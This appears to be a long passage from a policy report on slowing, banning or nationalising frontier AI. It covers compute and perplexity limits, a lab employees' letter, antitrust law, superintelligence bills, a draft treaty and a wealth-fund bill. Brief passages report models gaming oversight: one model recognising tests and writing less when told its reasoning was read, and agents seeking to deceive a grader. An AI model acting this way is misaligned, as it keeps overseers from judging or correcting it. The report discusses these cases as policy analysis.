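Perplexity is a poor measure of danger, though. It does not show what a model will do with its abilities, who can use the model or what safeguards surround it. It also does not measure ability very well. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time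 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test passage and on how a model divides it into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 20 for each, a model that divides the passage into 25 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that divides it into 20 has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its MAI-2 model, 0.819, only because the model divides text as OpenAI's models do and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. Pachocki's figures come from predicting OpenAI's internal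 code, which other developers normally cannot see.

A regulator could solve the comparison problem by using its own secret test text and a common unit. It would still need separate tests for hacking, autonomous research and resistance to monitoring, which Altman and Brockman do not specify. Most of the protection would come from these separate tests.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included Anthropic founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

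The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* credits this distinction with helping to win so many signatures. It also let people with different aims sign. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, explains in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A 90-day wait might satisfy him. It would probably not satisfy Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

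In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow this research down is a good response. Because much about these claims is uncertain, they recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. For example, developing ways to measure how much research AI does would be useful even if nobody ordered a slowdown.

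A slowdown aimed at automated research would not affect most uses of AI. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now even if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow.

### Why companies may need compulsion to slow down

Even if many developers want to slow down, they may need a law to make them do it. The usual explanation is that each would prefer a general slowdown but would lose by slowing alone. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one company.

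| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would do better if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a legal penalty of more than 1 point for racing, neither company would gain by breaking a slowdown that the other was keeping. The penalty would have to exceed 2 points to make a company slow down while its rival raced. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, both figures would double, so a slowdown that is hard to verify needs much harsher penalties.

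OpenAI's own rules reflect this logic. Since 2025, Rodriguez notes, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in autumn 2026 without waiting for their rivals, so slowing down alone is not always as damaging as in the table. Those delays lasted weeks, and a company might not be able to withstand a delay of a year.

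The argument also assumes that every company prefers a general slowdown to a general race. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted a critic, Giansiracusa, who gave a slowdown "zero chance" on the grounds that Musk would never slow down. Musk joined Amodei's call in September, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. A law that forced unwilling companies to slow down would need a different justification, such as the danger to the public.

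### Antitrust law

Companies could also try to escape the dilemma by signing a pacing agreement with one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could see such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

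A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement between AI companies lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on grounds of public safety. The closest European precedent may be a cartel case about car emissions, which Loupia recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026). In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over technology that cleans exhaust fumes. An agreement to slow AI would also restrict technical development, although it would hold back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement.

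*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that, nine days after the essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Public statements alone do not prove an agreement, but the suit shows that companies can face a legal challenge before agreeing on any specific limit.

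American officials have not been keen on an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats, but that policy covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack, and does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

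Legislation would avoid most of this antitrust risk. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer, none would have to make a deal with its rivals. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for a statute. OpenAI's shared standards carry more risk because they depend on developers agreeing to a common limit unless a government imposes one. The antitrust risk is therefore a better argument for compulsory limits than for an exemption.

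### Using the extra time

A slowdown reduces danger only if people use the extra time well. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as one of three ways to make AI development safer, alongside progress in safety methods and better evaluation of risk. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study how current models go wrong.

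Anthropic's own delay is a small example. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also revising the data and exercises it uses to train models. The security work has a clear result, but it is much harder to tell whether the other changes have made the models better aligned.

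Slowing development to allow more testing may not reveal whether a model is safe. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks for security work and more safety tests, but that its Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More weeks of the same tests would probably not have settled the question.

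This favours limits that end when developers reach a safety milestone over limits that end on a fixed date. But if nobody reached the milestone, the limit would in practice become a prohibition, and Amodei rejects a prohibition. Somebody also has to judge whether a developer has reached the milestone. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue in Common Dreams that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential dangers. They fear that companies would continue to take the same risks with official approval.

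### Checking how a company uses its own models

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company follows the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. The line between safety and capability research is often unclear. For example, if a new model writes better software for running experiments, both alignment and capability researchers could use it.

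An embedded evaluator with access to computing records could at least see who used the new model, when and for which project. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly controlled groups of computers, which should make such records more reliable. However, thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator would also struggle to trace ideas, because a researcher could learn something from the new model during a safety project and apply that knowledge to designing the next model without technically breaking the rule.

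For this reason, a waiting period is harder to enforce than a pause on very large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A waiting period would be easier to verify if it required developers to keep the new model off the systems staff use for capability research, rather than relying on researchers to describe their purpose honestly.

### Stored-up chips and ideas

Another objection is that a pause only postpones progress and then makes it more abrupt. Developers could keep buying chips and inventing better training methods during the pause, then use them all at once when it ended. If computing power doubles each year and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result each year, the first training run after a one-year pause could be equivalent to one four times as large as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in smaller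 steps, and people could have learned from the models in between.

But the pause in this example would still have delayed the more powerful model, without making it any more capable. The sudden jump would make the pause harmful overall only if losing those intermediate steps did more harm than the extra year did good. That could happen if researchers need stronger models to make progress on safety.

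A waiting period causes less of this build-up because developers keep training and releasing models. A ceiling could cause more, since slower companies would catch up with the leaders just below it and they could all move ahead together when it rose. Raising the ceiling in small steps, with time to study the models after each step, would limit the jump.

### The cost of delay

Delaying more capable models also delays their benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his estimate a long slowdown could lead to many deaths. Suppose that a one-year delay led to a million deaths that better AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. But if the worst plausible catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay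 would have to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain just to save as many lives as it lost. People who disagree about slowing AI may therefore agree about AI's benefits and differ mainly over how bad the worst outcome could be.

A waiting period would delay progress much less than a year's pause. In the four-month example, if researchers kept working with older models, a 90-day wait would delay the third new model by less than two months. But the case for any delay depends on whether it reduces the risk. A slowdown that gave the lead to a less careful developer, in China or elsewhere, could both postpone the benefits and increase the danger.

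## Bans on superintelligence by statute, court order or treaty

A ban prohibits some systems altogether, whereas a slowdown only delays them. A ban must define a machine that nobody has built, and the definition must be clear enough for a prosecutor or an inspector to recognise one. Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in Washington and one in London, define superintelligence by what a system can do, while a draft treaty from 2025 relies mainly on the amount of computing power used in training.

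### What the bans would forbid

Sanders and Casar published two definitions of superintelligence within three weeks. The first, in the 3 September summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second, which they gave when presenting the bill on 23 September, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams. Both also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

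The change matters for models already in use. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the earlier wording, Brockman would have come close to admitting a violation. The later wording would require a prosecutor to show that Astra outperforms people in most domains, and the published definition leaves open whether "people" means average adults or the best specialists.

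The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the list covers current models. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents spent days in July looking for ways to deceive a grader. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but when Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi, most of the model's hacking ability survived.

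In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step toward an international agreement. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The definition does not mention human intelligence. "Circumvent" is a low bar, since ordinary criminals also circumvent the police, so the definition is limited mainly by its requirement of "serious damage".

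*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This is the narrowest of the three definitions, but inspectors would seldom need it because the proposed treaty would limit training instead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose treaty team thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment in time.

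The table applies each measure to a current frontier model, a large team of agents, and an imaginary AI that outdoes every human hacker but has no other skills.

| Measure | Current frontier model | Large team of agents | Superhuman hacker with no other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, wording of 3 September | Arguably banned | Banned if the underlying model is | Banned only if it could disempower humanity |
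| Sanders–Casar, wording of 23 September | Probably outside the main ban, but may have banned precursor characteristics | Unclear whether the agents count as one AI | Banned only if it could disempower humanity |
| Sobel | Outside the main ban unless it could defeat state authorities | Could count as one system | Banned if it could seriously damage security by defeating state authorities |
| Draft treaty | Existing models stay in use, but nobody may train a new one above the limit | Allowed if the agents run on permitted models | Depends on the computing power used to train it |

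The American bill is hardest to apply to teams of agents. A million copies of a model could outwork any company even if each copy is only as good as a competent professional, so a court would have to decide whether to judge the copies separately or together. The British bill has less difficulty because it defines an AI system loosely, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified, and a whole team fits that description. The treaty's training limits do not depend on how many copies are running.

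The British bill departs far from the usual meaning of superintelligence. A program that could disable police and military networks might qualify even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as writing a letter. This is sensible for a law about national security, because the damage would be the same whatever else the program could do. Both bills would allow a superhuman chess program.

### Offences short of building superintelligence

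Building a system to find out whether it could defeat the armed forces would be unsafe, so the British bill also restricts what it calls precursors. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as a precursor resource, and large suppliers would record who uses it and report their capacity. The precursor skills would be hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction.

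A developer would commit an offence if it deliberately worked to improve one of these skills or recklessly risked developing superintelligence. If a skill improved materially, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk. The developer could argue that a reasonable company with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. But Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking through general progress in programming and reasoning, so almost any ambitious general-purpose model could trigger the presumption. The bill might therefore stop most frontier training in Britain well before anyone reached superintelligence.

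Automated AI research would itself be illegal, with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence: life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The offence would apply when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. A company could try to avoid liability by having an employee approve every stage with little review. The provision on precursor skills addresses this by disregarding "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the provision on automated research does not include those words.

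The bill's territorial reach matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the country. Staff who designed a model in London could therefore break the law even if the chips were in the United States.

Inspectors could enter business premises, test a company's models, and forbid the company to watch or record the tests. That last power would help stop developers from preparing models for known questions. The Home Secretary could also issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. The British government does not support this bill but is considering narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo,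 2026).

### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, because most frontier development takes place there. The two governments would form an executive council and recruit other states. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and apply sanctions where those incentives failed. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

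The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Member states could change both thresholds.

Governments would then have to find the chips. They would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity-use data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They would move the chips they found into monitored data centres. New chips would be easier to track. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that a handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips.

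Inspectors inside the data centres would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Barnett suggests that if states did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could demand to see everything the chips were doing. As a last resort, states could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but this would also end any useful work the chips did.

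The treaty would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, such as work on distributed training, which spreads a training run across many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Barnett thinks it would help that few people can advance the frontier, since a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

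The coalition would use export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans against violators, and would disrupt the project if these failed. For example, if a country outside the treaty started a run of 5×10^24 FLOP on smuggled chips, the coalition might notice an unexplained rise in electricity use and ask to inspect. If the country refused, the coalition would impose sanctions and cut off its chip supplies. If training continued, the coalition would have to choose between sabotage, perhaps by force, and letting the country finish.

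The drafters concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and cost industry money. They think governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They expect it to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

### Computing power as a legal limit

Engineers estimate the computing power used to train a language model as

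FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. A model with 2×10^11 parameters (200 billion) trained on 10^13 tokens (10 trillion) therefore needs

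6 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

That run would be 12 times the treaty's limit and slightly above the 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's framework, but only about an eighth of the 10^26 in the FRONTIER Act. The developer could comply with the treaty by keeping the same number of parameters and cutting the training text to about 0.8 trillion tokens. The limit would also have ruled out models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4×10^24 FLOP.

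Outsiders usually have to guess these figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates were typically too high. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss many of the models that legislators mean to cover. The treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so it would still cover such models even if the estimates were far too high.

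Better training methods are a bigger problem for the treaty. Kaplan says they account for most of the recent growth in capability, and Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four years at the slowest rate, or in a little over one year at the fastest. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore stop limiting capability within a few years unless states also restricted research or kept lowering the limit.

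### A lawsuit, a compact and the threat of sabotage

Campaigners have also gone to court to seek a ban that Congress has not passed. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

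California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must normally show that they have lost money or property because of it. That is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The judge would also have to decide which models to forbid without the help of a statutory definition or a technical agency. An order would bind only the companies in the case. Even an unsuccessful suit could force companies to hand over internal documents about the risks, which may be its most useful result.

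The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to start by using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", a set of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it cannot enforce its declarations. A promise of human control also does not specify which systems to forbid, so the compact would be a ban only if states later added limits and inspections.

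Supporters of a proposal called "Plan A" want open monitoring of training runs. If rivals could watch each other's training, neither would have to assume that the other was racing in secret. However, inspectors who see enough to judge how capable a model will be may also learn how to build it. Open monitoring could therefore help a lagging country catch up, which the leading country would see as a drawback.

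In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no agreement between states. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

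One important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas here a state would have to strike before its rival finished a system. It would be relying on intelligence about abilities that even developers struggle to measure. A mistaken strike could start a war, and a successful one would destroy chips but not the knowledge of how to use them. The draft treaty also keeps sabotage as a last resort, but its inspections would give states better information first.

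### The race with China

Opponents of a ban argue that a country that stops gives the lead to one that continues. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot". Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection depends on how long the lead is, whether China would continue, and whether the winner could control what it had built.

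The evidence suggests that American companies lead Chinese ones by months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In December 2026, Raschka put the lead at about three months, comparing the best public American models with the best Chinese model that anyone can download. If both countries had been advancing at the same rate and only the United States stopped for a year, a three-month American lead would become a nine-month Chinese one. The Chinese lead would be smaller if Chinese developers depended on copying new American models, because they would have less to copy.

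A three-month lead is also a poor reason to keep racing. It leaves the leader little time to make AI safe before anyone else builds it, which is how supporters of racing often say the lead could be used. The objection is therefore strong against a long American halt that no other country matches, but much weaker against a treaty that stops both countries.

Whether such a treaty could work depends partly on how much hardware a violator would need to hide. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. They would need a very large building and a great deal of electricity, which other governments would have a fair chance of noticing. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 1,000 chips to finish in the same time. The treaty's low limit gives more protection against dangerous models but makes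 violations easier to hide.

Barnett identifies military data centres as a particular difficulty. A government that was obeying the treaty might still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into them, so the rival could not tell whether a refusal was hiding a violation. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty because they are missing from the usual records. Verification can be imperfect as long as governments discover a secret project early enough to respond before it produces anything decisive, but that becomes harder as training needs fewer chips.

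The most basic disagreement is over whether the country that builds superintelligence first could control it. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else, rather than a weapon a country could wield. If so, a country would gain nothing by building it first, and China has as much reason as the United States to stop. If the builder could control the system, being first might be a great advantage, and each side would have a reason to cheat on a treaty.

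A calculation with invented scores shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose a government scores winning the race with a system it controls at 100, a rival doing so at 20, an agreed halt at 50, and a catastrophe in which nobody has control at 0. If it has an even chance of winning, it should prefer the halt once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 17%. If it is 80% sure of winning, the threshold rises to about 40%. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. People who accept his range could therefore disagree about a treaty because they disagree about who is ahead. A president who believes that his country leads "by a lot" would need far more evidence of danger than one who thinks the race is close.

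Early in 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it, and Amodei said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. These offers commit the two company leaders to little while no treaty is in prospect, but they mean that the race objection, as they put it, is an argument for negotiating.

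The Sanders–Casar bill is open to the objection because its pause would begin without waiting for China. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to slow foreign developers, but a three-month lead could be gone long before negotiations finished. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the pause only when an agreement took effect, or by setting an early review date. Britain would have less to lose under Sobel's bill because it does not lead the race, although Google could respond by moving DeepMind's work abroad.

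### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Waiting for an agreement is also risky because, Barnett argues, governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He groups the developments that could cause this into four categories: the spread of chips, the erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also rates how reversible each development would be.

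Some changes would be reversible. A government that refuses inspections could later accept them, and AI companies could lose political influence. Others, such as the spread of chips to many hidden places or the dependence of whole economies on AI, would be hard to undo. Barnett considers better training methods and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models almost impossible to reverse.

A finished model is hard to contain because running it takes much less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, but a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a country deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it could not prove this to its rivals. Governments would then have to monitor small computers as well as large data centres.

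A weakness of the draft treaty is that it would let people go on using existing models, which could reasonably have seemed safe enough in 2025. Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models includes those that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's own research suggests that some current models may belong in that category. If they do, a treaty that stopped only training would leave the most important tool for further progress in use.

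Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, admits that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives, and recommends caution for that reason. But the same argument could justify a ban at any time, even while the danger is remote. It better supports cheap preparations, such as recording where chips go and developing ways to inspect data centres, which would also be useful for a slowdown or an approval system.

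Preparations also carry a risk of misuse, because a state that can see what every large computer is doing could use that knowledge against companies or critics. Legislators could reduce this risk by restricting what inspectors may do with the information. Sobel's bill, for example, allows its use only to enforce the act or investigate offences under it.

### The case against a permanent ban

The Sanders–Casar bill's pause on advanced AI would end once a federal regulator had rules in place, but its ban on superintelligence has no end date. The treaty and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement both allow superintelligence once it can be built safely. If researchers solved alignment in 2040, a permanent ban would still prevent any benefits of a safe superintelligence, including medical treatments that people might not find for decades without it.

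Congress can repeal any statute, so the practical difference between a permanent ban and a conditional one is who can lift it. If the ban were permanent, people who believed they had solved alignment would need to win a vote in both chambers, whereas a conditional ban would require them to convince whoever judged the condition. Requiring a vote gives the public more say, but a determined minority could block repeal for years. An expert authority could decide faster, though companies that stood to earn trillions of dollars would put it under heavy pressure to find that the condition had been met.

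A permanent ban also becomes harder to enforce as training methods improve. Barnett warns that limits on computing power would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to choose between abandoning the ban and monitoring ordinary people's computers. Strict limits on research could postpone that choice, but they would have to last as long as the ban and apply in every country.

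Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion column, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to giving a cabinet department power to decide which systems may proceed, because the department could become politicised. The risk is larger under this bill than under most approval schemes, because its penalties include long prison sentences and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as the forced dissolution of a company. Vague definitions make such penalties worse, since an official who could treat almost any current model as having a "precursor characteristic" would have great power over every developer.

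Supporters of a ban reply that some dangers justify such powers. A former British defence secretary who long regarded nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity calls for prohibition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a ban that lasted too long would be a much smaller mistake than one that ended too soon. This argument supports making a ban difficult to lift, but it does not require a ban with no condition for ending it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of current development. Yet in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, even he said only that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

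## State ownership and state-run AI projects

A government can restrict what private companies build by banning or licensing AI models. If it owns a company, it can also decide what the company builds, who may use its models and where the profits go. But people use "nationalisation" for several arrangements, some of which give the government almost no control.

| Arrangement | Example | What the government controls | What private developers can do |
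|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, held by the US government since 2025 | Very little, unless its shares carry special rights | Carry on as before |
| Half or majority ownership | Senator Sanders's wealth-fund bill | Votes and board seats at each company | Keep competing, with the government as co-owner |
| Public developer, or "public option" | Public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore | Its own models | Compete with the public laboratory |
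| Single state-run project | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | All frontier development | Nothing at the frontier |

A government's financial stake in a company can be separate from its control over it. The US government got its Intel shares by converting $11.1 billion of subsidies and took no board seats, according to Thubron (2026) in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, so it gains if Intel does well but cannot tell the company what to make. A "golden share", by contrast, lets its holder veto certain decisions even if the share is worth almost nothing. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals of both kinds for AI companies: non-voting shares that would pay the public a dividend, and golden shares that would let governments intervene when public safety is threatened.

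### The Sanders wealth-fund bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. The act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. The tax would cover developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, AI data centres, makers of AI chips and advanced robotics firms. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the fund would own half of only the AI business.

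A "50% tax on stock" could mean different things. The table shows three versions for a company with 100 shares.

| Method | Shares the fund receives | Total shares afterwards | Fund's ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders hand over half their shares | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The company issues new shares equal to half the existing number | 50 | 150 | 33.3% |
| The company issues as many new shares as already exist | 100 | 200 | 50% |

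A company with *N* existing shares must issue *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*) new shares to give the fund a fraction *f* of its equity. If *f* is one half, it must issue *N* new shares, which doubles the total.

Sanders's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the tax as 50% of all outstanding equity, which could mean the second method. The bill requires the third method, because the Treasury must hold 50% of the equity "immediately after" the company pays, and only newly issued shares count. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, also arrives at 100 new shares in the same example. For a company worth $1 trillion, the difference between a one-third stake and a half stake is about $167 billion.

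The fund would receive half of each class of shares, giving it half the votes even when founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, for a total of 190 votes. If the fund instead received 100 ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 34% of the votes. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

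With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. In practice it would usually win, because some shareholders don't vote. If the holders of four-fifths of the other shares voted, the fund would have about 56% of the votes cast.

A seven-member commission would cast these votes and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. However, if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists.

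The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A director who voted to delay a dangerous model would therefore have legal protection that directors normally lack.

The financial promises are less convincing. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value, or $350 billion, annually. If the fund kept all its shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, since half would go to other shareholders. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Unless the companies became far more profitable, the fund would have to pay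 people much less or sell shares, and with them some of its votes.

The bill had no official cosponsors at its launch, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### President Trump's interest in public stakes

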